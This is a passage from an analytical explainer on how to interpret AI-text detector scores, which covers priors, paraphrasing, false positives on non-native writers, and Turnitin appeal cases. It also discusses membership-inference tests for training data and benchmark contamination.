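The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as often the detector flags a machine text as a human one. Suppose models write 10% of the essays in a course, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. In the tests by Shill and Nandi, Binoculars flagged 74% of unedited machine texts and about 1% of unedited human texts, a likelihood ratio of about 74. The odds after a flag are about 74 to 9, so the probability that a model wrote a flagged essay is about 89%.

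The next table repeats the calculation for texts that all went through the same edit, whoever wrote them.

| Edit to every text | TPR | FPR | Probability of machine authorship after a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 1% | 89% | 2.8% |
| Paraphrased with DIPPER | 68% | 14% | 35% | 4.0% |
| A fifth of the words replaced with synonyms | 30% | at most 0.3% | at least 92% | 7.2% |

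If models wrote 100 of 1,000 paraphrased essays and people wrote the other 900, the detector would flag 68 of the model-written essays and 126 of the human-written ones. Most of the flagged essays would therefore be human-written, provided that a human essay still counts as human-written after it is paraphrased.

The probability that a model wrote a flagged essay depends as much on the prior, meaning the probability before seeing the score, as on the detector. For unedited texts, a flagged essay has a 43% chance of being written by a model if models write 1% of the essays, and a 99% chance if they write half. An examiner who already has other grounds for suspicion, such as references to articles that don't exist, can start from a higher prior, but should not count those grounds again after seeing the score.

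The 89% is a rough estimate. Binoculars flagged 6 of the 720 human texts held back for testing, and the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 0.3% to 1.8%. Across that interval, the probability ranges from 96% down to 82%. The likelihood ratio of 74 is also an average over all flagged texts, and a text that barely crosses the threshold is usually weaker evidence than one far beyond it.

### An unknown edit history

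An examiner who sees only the finished text usually can't tell whether the 89% or the 35% applies. Some writers will have used a paraphrasing tool and others won't. If a share *a* of the human texts and a share *b* of the machine texts went through DIPPER, the error rates are mixtures:

FPR = 0.01 × (1 − *a*) + 0.14 × *a*

TPR = 0.74 × (1 − *b*) + 0.68 × *b*

If the prior probability that a model wrote a text is 10%, a flag raises it to 77% when a tenth of human writers and half of model users use paraphrasing tools. A flag raises it to 52% when half of human writers and a tenth of model users do. The share of human writers who paraphrase matters far more than the share of model users who do, because paraphrasing multiplies the false positive rate by 14 and hardly changes the true positive rate. Few schools or companies know how many of their human writers use these tools, but an examiner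 can calculate the probability for several plausible shares and report the range.

The range covers only some of the uncertainty, because a different paraphraser would give different rates and the measured rates come from old generators.

### What a missing flag shows

If a fifth of the words in every text are replaced with synonyms, the detector misses 70% of the machine texts, so a missing flag lowers the probability of machine authorship only from 10% to 7.2%. On code from current models, the six likelihood scores catch less than 1% of the files at a 1% FPR, so a missing flag leaves the prior probability essentially unchanged.

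A score far on the human side doesn't show that a human wrote the text. When Hans and colleagues gave Binoculars random sequences of tokens, the average ratio was about 1.35, compared with about 1 for human texts. The detector classified this gibberish as human because no language model would be likely to produce it. A program that swaps words clumsily can push a machine-written text's score in the same direction.

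### Human writers with a higher risk of a flag

An average false positive rate can hide a much higher rate for some writers. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven detectors in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* and found an average false positive rate of about 61% on 91 essays by non-native speakers and about 5% on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. At a rate of 61%, even a detector that caught every machine-written text would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, so a positive result would raise a 10% prior probability that a text is machine-written to 15%.

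To test whether vocabulary was the cause, Liang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to make the word choices in the non-native essays sound more like a native speaker's. The average share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the words in the American essays, the share of those flagged rose to 57%. The detectors therefore flagged the non-native writers' own wording more often than ChatGPT's edited version of it.

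Of the 91 essays, 89 received a flag from at least one of the seven detectors, and 18 received flags from all seven. An examiner who ran all seven and acted on any flag would have accused nearly every writer. Several detectors may react to the same narrow vocabulary, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and their likelihood ratios can't simply be multiplied.

The comparison between the two groups is limited because the essays came from different sources and answered different questions, the samples were small, and most of the detectors relied on GPT-2. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied that it found a significant gap between native and non-native writers only in texts shorter than its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from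 a website where learners of English ask for feedback, and did equally well on grammar-corrected versions of the same essays.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided comparing different writers by scoring 135,389 documents by non-native speakers before and after a professional editor corrected each one. One of the three researchers works for the editing company that supplied the documents. The table shows some of their false positive rates for documents from 2018 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a modern chat model.

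| Detector | Original flagged | Edited version flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MAGE (trained) | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| RADAR (trained) | 88.3% | 86.4% |

The absolute rates in this table mean little. Park and colleagues converted every score to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the cut-off for all of them, which was clearly wrong for log-likelihood. The near-zero rates for Binoculars could also come from the cut-off. The test included no machine-written texts, so it doesn't show how many Binoculars would catch at 0.5. The changes after editing are better evidence, although a second table in the paper gives the rise for Fast-DetectGPT as 5.4 points instead of 6.4.

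Fast-DetectGPT flagged more documents after a native speaker edited them, whereas the 2023 detectors flagged fewer after ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary. The type of editing may explain the difference. A professional editor mainly removes errors and awkward phrases, which a language model gives low probability, while a request for better word choices brings in rarer words. If so, non-native English writers don't all face the same false positive rate. A learner with a small vocabulary and few errors would be at greater risk than one who makes many mistakes.

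A detector can also repeatedly flag the same person's unaided writing. *AI and academic misconduct*, by the OIA, which reviews student complaints in England and Wales, describes a student who argued that their university's software was biased against their writing. The student pointed out that the software had already flagged an earlier essay, which the university later accepted as the student's own. The university eventually found no misconduct, as Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* reports. If a detector flags 40% of a person's unaided writing, a flag on that person's next essay has a likelihood ratio of at most 2.5, whatever the average FPR.

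### Texts that a model has memorised

Famous texts can score as machine-written because they appear many times in the scoring model's training data, as the US Constitution does under Binoculars. Emi (2025), in *Why Perplexity and Burstiness Fail to Detect AI*, gives a similar example, the Declaration of Independence. Its words have uniformly low perplexity under GPT-2, and the much-quoted first sentence has the lowest. Emi writes for Pangram, which sells a competing detector that doesn't use perplexity.

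The same article claims that perplexity detectors very often flag Wikipedia articles, but gives no rate. In tests by Cui and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT flagged none of 1,000 Wikipedia articles at a strict threshold. Appearing in the training data is evidently not enough to get a text flagged, and the text may need to appear there many times.

Hans and colleagues regard the flags on memorised texts as consistent with what Binoculars measures, which is how likely a similar language model would be to produce the text, and a model could produce the Constitution. When the whole text is famous, an examiner can easily find the source with a search. Long quotations, standard contract clauses and licence headers are harder to notice in an otherwise original document, and they may lower its perplexity. The examiner can remove them and score the rest, using a threshold based on human texts prepared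 in the same way.

### What the score is supposed to show

The calculation so far compares a text written entirely by a model with one written entirely by a person. People often use a score to support other claims, and each claim needs its own error rates.

For the claim that a model wrote only part of a text, the TPR can be far lower. With the two-adapter ratio of Xu and colleagues at a 1% FPR and a 10% prior, the results for code are:

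| Claim about the file | TPR | Probability after a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model wrote all of it from a specification | 79.4% | 90% | 2.3% |
| A model filled gaps in a human file | 5.7% | 39% | 9.6% |

A missing flag is good evidence that a model didn't write the whole text, but almost no evidence that it didn't write part of it. Ordinary classifiers also have trouble detecting partial model use. The best one that Xu and colleagues compared had an AUROC of at least 0.945 on files that a model had written from scratch, but only 0.647 and 0.565 on files where a model had changed or refilled passages in the middle. A flag on the whole file also doesn't show which passages a model wrote.

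A claim that a model edited a human text is even harder to support, because editing can raise or lower the score. Light polishing by GPT-4o made GLTR flag six times as many human texts, while ChatGPT's changes to the essays by non-native speakers cut the share flagged by four fifths. An examiner who doesn't know the original score can't infer from the final one that the text was edited.

Showing that a particular model wrote a text means ruling out every other model as well as every person. Binoculars uses Falcon-7B to measure predictability, but a flag doesn't mean that Falcon wrote the text. Xu and colleagues trained their machine adapter on files from four models together, so their ratio doesn't distinguish those models from one another. Identifying the generator would require error rates measured on texts from other generators, including ones released after the detector was trained.

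A score alone cannot show that someone broke a rule, because whether they did also depends on what the rule allowed, which may include spelling correction, translation or code completion.

### Records and deliberate marks

Other kinds of evidence don't depend on how predictable the wording is. They include records of how a text was written and watermarks added by the generator. Edits affect them differently.

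| Evidence | What it can show | Effect of editing the final text |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts and version history | How the text developed | None on the earlier versions |
| A provider's stored outputs | That a model produced a very similar text | Rewording weakens the match |
| A watermark | That a marked model produced the wording | Replacing words weakens the mark |
| A known original | That someone copied and rewrote it | Depends on what the comparison ignores |

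Each edit adds to a text's version history, so ordinary corrections strengthen the record. The record can still mislead, because a person can type out a model's answer slowly and revise it. Many honest writers keep no drafts, so a missing history is weak evidence of machine authorship.

Krishna and colleagues proposed a defence against paraphrasing in which the provider stores what its model writes and compares new texts with it by meaning. A paraphrase changes most of the words but keeps most of the meaning. The search covers only that provider's stored outputs, so it can't find text from a model that someone runs on their own computer. Interpreting a match correctly also requires the original request, because a student who pastes in a finished essay for correction gets back a very similar text, which the provider then stores.

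A common type of watermark uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens and makes the generator favour the green ones. Suppose a fixed green list accounts for a quarter of the tokens in ordinary text. An unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain about 50 green tokens, give or take 6, and a marked one might contain 100. If an editor without the key replaced a fifth of the marked text's tokens, it would still contain about 90 green ones, far more than expected by chance. Unlike a perplexity-based score, the count doesn't rise because a person writes plainly or corrects a comma. But if a person has a watermarking model paraphrase their own essay, the result carries the watermark.

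*SWaRL* (Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a code generator to leave a signature that a second model can detect. The training rewards the generator for programs that pass their tests and for programs whose signature the second model detects. Refactoring lowered the AUROC of this detection by an average of 6.4%. The result applies only to code from a generator whose owner has chosen to mark its output.

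When the suspected original is available, an examiner can compare the two programs directly. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) had three models rewrite Java files, compiled the results and compared short sequences of machine instructions. Compiling discards layout and comments, and the instruction sequences don't contain variable names, so changing any of these barely affects the comparison. Sequences of two instructions worked best, with an average score of 0.83. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of rewritten copies recognised and the share of unrelated files told apart.

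Fedorov and colleagues chose the threshold on the same files they tested, so the 0.83 is optimistic. If the method classified 83% of unrelated files correctly, a search through 1,000 of them could return about 170 false matches, so it is better suited to checking a specific suspicion than to a broad search. The method detects copying, but a person who rewrote the program by hand could produce the same match.

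### Decisions by courts, an ombudsman and universities

Recent decisions have mostly depended on how institutions used a detector's output, and less on the detector's accuracy. They concern commercial products, mainly Turnitin, whose scores are not plain perplexity.

In January 2026 a New York trial court annulled a finding that a first-year student at Adelphi University had used AI to write a history essay. The professor's report relied on a Turnitin score of 100%. The student denied using AI to write the essay and submitted results from two other detectors that put the chance of AI authorship at 0%. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, held that the university had failed to consider those results, had not let the student bring an adviser, and had given the appeal to the official who issued the original decision. The professor had also sent the student an email that, in the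 judge's view, undermined the accusation. The court ordered the university to clear the student's record. It did not rule on Turnitin's accuracy or on which detector was right.

The contradictory results show that a detector's percentage means little by itself. If 100% and 0% were both probabilities that a model wrote the same essay, at least one would be completely wrong.

The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* (2025) includes a case about the difference between looking up synonyms and having a model paraphrase. After Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment, the student told the university in an oral examination that they had used Google to find synonyms because English was not their first language. The university later described this as an admission of using AI to translate and paraphrase, but the OIA read the transcript and found no such admission. The university had also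 failed to ask for notes or drafts, which its own procedures required, or to consider whether the detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The OIA recommended a fresh decision on the allegations, but considered the university's separate finding of collusion with another person reasonable.

In another case in OIA's *AI and academic misconduct*, a student responded to a Turnitin flag by providing earlier versions of the essay. The university gave more weight to invented references in the final version, which are evidence separate from the flag and wouldn't be removed by rewording the essay. But it hadn't explained why it found the drafts unconvincing, and it agreed to reconsider the case. OIA's *Casework note*, guidance published with these summaries, places the burden of proof on the university. It recommends that universities state whether they suspect the whole text or only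 part of it, and weigh detector results against other evidence.

Courts can uphold a penalty when the evidence other than the score is strong enough. Brown (2026) reports in *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal* that in February 2026 the Minnesota Court of Appeals affirmed the expulsion of a doctoral student whose examiners had seen signs of AI use in his exam answers.

Some universities have stopped using Turnitin's AI detection. Curtin University's *Update on Turnitin AI-Detection Tool* (2025) announced that it would switch the feature off from January 2026. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* cites cost, unreliability and bias, and adds that no product can effectively identify AI text. That last claim is too broad for the best current detectors, given the very low error rates Desai and colleagues measured.

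### What an honest report of a score states

- The detector and its version, the scoring models, the threshold and the score itself, including how far it is from the threshold.
- How much of the text the detector scored, and any cleaning, quotations or comments removed first.
- The claim under test: that a model wrote all of the text, wrote part of it, edited it, or that a particular model was the source.
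- The TPR and FPR for that claim, with confidence intervals, measured on texts of similar length and kind by similar writers.
- What the examiner knows about edits to the text, and the likelihood ratio under each plausible edit history.
- The prior behind any stated probability, and the reason for choosing it.
- The results of every other detector tried, including those that did not flag the text.
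- Any drafts, version history or explanation from the writer, and how the examiner weighed them.

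## Using the same scores to show what a model was trained on

People also use likelihood scores to argue that a text was in a model's training data, because a model should assign a higher likelihood to text it was trained on. Researchers call this membership inference, and they call texts in the training data members and all others non-members. Copyright owners could use such a test to show that a developer trained a model on their books, and benchmark designers could use it to check whether a model was trained on their questions.

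Current scores give only weak evidence of what a model was trained on, even before anyone edits the text. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective*, tested a new score on Stack Exchange posts. Its AUROC for separating posts in the training data from other posts was 0.63 on the originals and 0.58 on paraphrases. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, paraphrased the training data instead. With a common form of fine-tuning that uses relatively little computing power, the average AUROC of eight existing scores fell from 0.66–0.69 to 0.56–0.60, depending on the kind of text.

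### The loss threshold and Min-K% Prob

The simplest test measures a text's mean surprisal under the suspect model and flags the text as a member of the training set if the value is below a threshold. Training minimises this same quantity, called the loss, so the test is known as a loss threshold. It is the plain perplexity detector with the suspect model as the scoring model.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed a score that uses only the least likely tokens. (This is a different team from the one behind DetectCodeGPT.) They assume that an unseen text usually contains a few words that the model finds very improbable, while a text from the training data contains fewer of them:

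Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(token *t*), summed over the E least likely tokens

E is k% of the number of tokens. Shi and colleagues set k to 20, so the score for a ten-token text is the mean log-probability of its two least likely tokens. In the next table, an editor changes "released" to "issued". The surprisals are invented, and the example ignores the edit's effect on later words.

| | The | band | released / issued | its | first | album | in | the | early | spring |
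|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| Edited | 1.5 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 0.8 |

The mean log-likelihood falls from −1.4 to −1.8. Min-K% Prob falls from −3.0 (the mean for "band" and "early") to −4.5 (the mean for "issued" and "band"). If the thresholds are −2.0 and −3.5 respectively, the mean log-likelihood still classifies the text as a member of the training set, but Min-K% Prob no longer does.

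Clipping makes authorship scores less sensitive to edits by limiting the influence of the most surprising tokens. Min-K% Prob, however, uses only those tokens. *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that it also tends to wrongly flag texts the model was not trained on when they are made up of common words.

### Why some scores seem to survive a paraphrase

Ke and colleagues' score, ETD, subtracts half of the expected surprisal from the actual surprisal at each position, and counts each distinct token only where it first appears. Like Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, it gives less weight to low surprisal where the context leaves little choice of words. The table shows AUROCs averaged over five open models released between 2021 and 2023.

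| Score | WikiMIA, original | WikiMIA, paraphrased | StackMIAsub, original | StackMIAsub, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.645 | 0.637 | 0.589 | 0.551 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.676 | 0.674 | 0.593 | 0.552 |
| ETD | 0.696 | 0.688 | 0.628 | 0.582 |

Paraphrasing barely affects the results on WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia texts, but removes between a third and a half of the advantage over chance on StackMIAsub, a set of Stack Exchange posts. ETD's detection rate there, at a 5% false-positive rate, falls from 14.4% to 9.9%.

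The scores' stability on WikiMIA is probably not good evidence that they detect training data. Shi and colleagues built WikiMIA from articles about events, with members from before 2017 and non-members from 2023 onwards. In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier on word counts, without running any language model. It separated WikiMIA's members from its non-members with an AUROC of 0.99, mostly using the years mentioned, but reached only 0.61 on StackMIAsub. A paraphrased article about 2023 still describes events that an older model wasn't trained on, so a score can stay stable under paraphrasing because it measures how recent those events are.

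The same problem affects a claim about copyrighted books. Shi and colleagues set a threshold for Min-K% Prob using 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023. They then tested excerpts from 100 other copyrighted books on GPT-3. For nearly 90% of these books, the score flagged more than half of the excerpts. The score had separated the two groups of 50 with an AUROC of 0.88, but the word-count classifier of Meeus and colleagues reached 0.94 on the published version of this collection, partly because of formatting differences such as "didn't" versus "did not". A threshold set this way may flag older books whether or not the model was trained on them.

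### Members and non-members from the same source

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, removed the difference in dates. They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and drew members from the training portion of that data and non-members from the test portion. They then repeated the Wikipedia test with non-members from August 2023 or later. The results below are for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

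| Score | AUROC, same period | AUROC, newer non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 0.516 | 0.680 |
| Min-K% Prob | 0.517 | 0.719 |
| Loss compared with a second model's loss | 0.579 | 0.796 |

Most of the apparent success came from the choice of non-members. Duan and colleagues give two reasons for the near-chance results in the middle column. First, a large model usually sees each training text about once, among a huge number of others, so a single text leaves little trace. Second, unseen texts share a lot of wording with the training data. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the unseen Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. For unseen GitHub code, the figure was 76.9%.

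ETD does somewhat better on a similar collection, with an average AUROC of 0.60. GitHub code raises this average considerably. For the largest model, the AUROC is 0.87 on GitHub code, 0.59 on Wikipedia and 0.55 on web pages. The GitHub figure should be read with caution, because in two published versions of this collection, Meeus and colleagues could partly separate member code from non-member code by word counts alone. This was possible because non-members that overlapped with the training data had been removed, leaving mostly unusual files.

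Repeated training on a set of texts clearly separates their scores from those of unseen texts. Ke and colleagues took 111 texts that a model had not seen, chose 56 at random and trained the model on them repeatedly. The mean surprisal of the two groups differed by 0.04 nats before this training, 0.94 after eight passes and 2.63 after sixteen. Random assignment rules out date and topic as explanations, but sixteen passes over 56 texts is very different from ordinary training on web text.

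More elaborate methods haven't solved the problem for single texts. Hayes and Shumailov (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained many additional models for comparison, but the AUROC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that the approach works only when a tester combines many documents.

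### Editing the text or the training data

Duan and colleagues also tested edited copies of training texts. They replaced 5% of the tokens with words of similar meaning and kept the threshold that flagged 10% of texts outside the training data. With loss as the score, this threshold flagged only 2.3% of the edited Wikipedia texts, so lightly edited training texts were flagged less often than texts the model had never seen.

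Only the members were edited, so this test doesn't show that the edits removed all evidence of training. In a second experiment, swapping one token for a random one reduced the flagged share to zero. That drop is surprisingly large, because one odd token in a text of 100 to 200 words should raise the mean surprisal by only about 0.1 nats. Something other than the edit may have contributed.

Ertan and colleagues edited texts before training instead of after. They consider a developer who trains a model on rewritten copyrighted texts, after which someone tests the model with the originals. Their procedure leaves headings, citations and code unchanged. A language model writes three versions of each prose section, and the procedure picks the one that best keeps the meaning while changing the wording. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B for three passes over either the originals or the paraphrases.

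With LoRA, which trains a small number of added weights, paraphrasing the training text cut the average detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate from 4–6% to 2–3%. The models trained on paraphrases answered questions on the material about as well as those trained on the originals. But when fine-tuning changed all of the model's weights, the AUROC stayed between 0.7 and 0.8 even after paraphrasing.

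Ertan and colleagues conclude that these scores aren't enough evidence on their own in a copyright dispute. They note that in *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a US case about training on books, the court relied on documents and the company's admissions and didn't consider technical analysis of the model. The result with full fine-tuning shows that rewording doesn't reliably hide the use of a text.

### Reworded benchmark questions

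A developer who has the training data can search it directly for benchmark questions, usually by looking for long sequences of words that occur in both. For example, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) had language models rephrase web pages into training text, then flagged any document that shared ten consecutive words or tokens with a benchmark item. In the worst case, this flagged 0.057% of the documents, which the paper calls negligible contamination.

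Checking for ten-word matches can't rule out reworded benchmark questions in the training data. If a web page contained a benchmark question and the model rephrased it, the new version could easily lack any ten-word match and still give away the answer. Yang, Chiang and colleagues had already raised the problem of rephrased test items in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023). Meeus and colleagues likewise warn that removing exact matches leaves behind near-duplicates, translations and texts with the same meaning.

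Likelihood scores don't fill this gap, because their signal is also weaker when the model was trained on a reworded copy. Another approach is to reword the questions and see whether the model gets worse at answering them. *SPENCE* (2026) does this for questions that a model has to translate into database queries. Accuracy fell considerably as the sentence structure moved further from the original, which the paper treats as a possible sign of memorisation.

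But models can also be sensitive to the wording of questions they haven't seen. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found that rewording changed results in both directions, and warned that this sensitivity can look like contamination. Applying the same rewordings to questions written after the model's training would help separate the two explanations.

### Transforming code from a training set

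Rao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *CODEMORPH*, tried to make contaminated code usable for testing again. They took 100 files from The Stack, the published training data of the code model StarCoder, and had GPT-4-class models apply up to 26 kinds of edit, such as renaming, changing loops, moving conditions into new functions and adding code that never runs. After each edit, CODEMORPH checks that the file compiles and uses three other models to check that the code still behaves the same way. It keeps the edit only if it hasn't made the file more similar to the original.

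StarCoder then had to fill in one, three or five missing lines in the original and transformed files. Its accuracy was an average of 24.67 percentage points lower on the transformed files. For single missing lines in Python, it fell from 80% to 35%. Single edits had little effect in a preliminary test on two files, where accuracy was 94.3% across the edited versions.

Rao and colleagues attribute the drop to StarCoder no longer being able to rely on memorised patterns. But they transformed only code that StarCoder had seen, so the edits may simply have made the files harder to complete. *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?* supports this alternative, because similar edits made code more surprising even in projects outside the models' training data. Some edits also made the task easier, such as replacing a complicated condition with a call to a new function. The experiment measured completion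 accuracy, so it doesn't show how far a loss threshold or Min-K% Prob would move.

### What an edit means for each claim

Tests of whether a model was trained on a text sometimes use the same calculation as AI detectors. Shi and colleagues describe one such membership test, the neighbourhood attack, as identical to DetectGPT. A high score counts as evidence that the model was trained on the text when used as a membership test, and that a machine wrote it when used for AI detection. In their results, paraphrasing lowered the attack's average AUROC from 0.67 to 0.62, while that of plain perplexity stayed at about 0.67.

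Low surprisal can't show whether a model wrote a text or was trained on it. A memorised text such as the US Constitution can look machine-written, and a model may assign very low surprisal to its own new output even though it has never trained on it. Common phrases and narrow subjects lower the surprisal in both cases, and an unusual synonym raises it.

An edit has a different meaning for each claim. When a model paraphrases a person's essay, people may disagree about who wrote the result. When a paraphrase of a text is in the training data, everyone may agree about what happened and still disagree about whether the model was trained on that text. The answer depends on why someone is asking:

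| Question | Does a reworded copy in the training data count? |
|---|---|
| Did the developer train on this exact file? | No |
| Has the model seen this benchmark question? | Yes, if the copy helps it answer |
| Did the model learn private information? | Yes, if the copy contains the information |
| Did the developer use protected expression? | It depends on how much of the expression remains |

Duan and colleagues give an example of private information, "Product launch in Q2, 2025", which reveals the same plan when reworded as "Q2 2025 release". In their own experiment, the loss threshold's error rate on edited Wikipedia articles depends on whether those articles count as members. They counted them as non-members, so the error rate was only 2.3%, but an auditor who counted them as members would report 97.7%.
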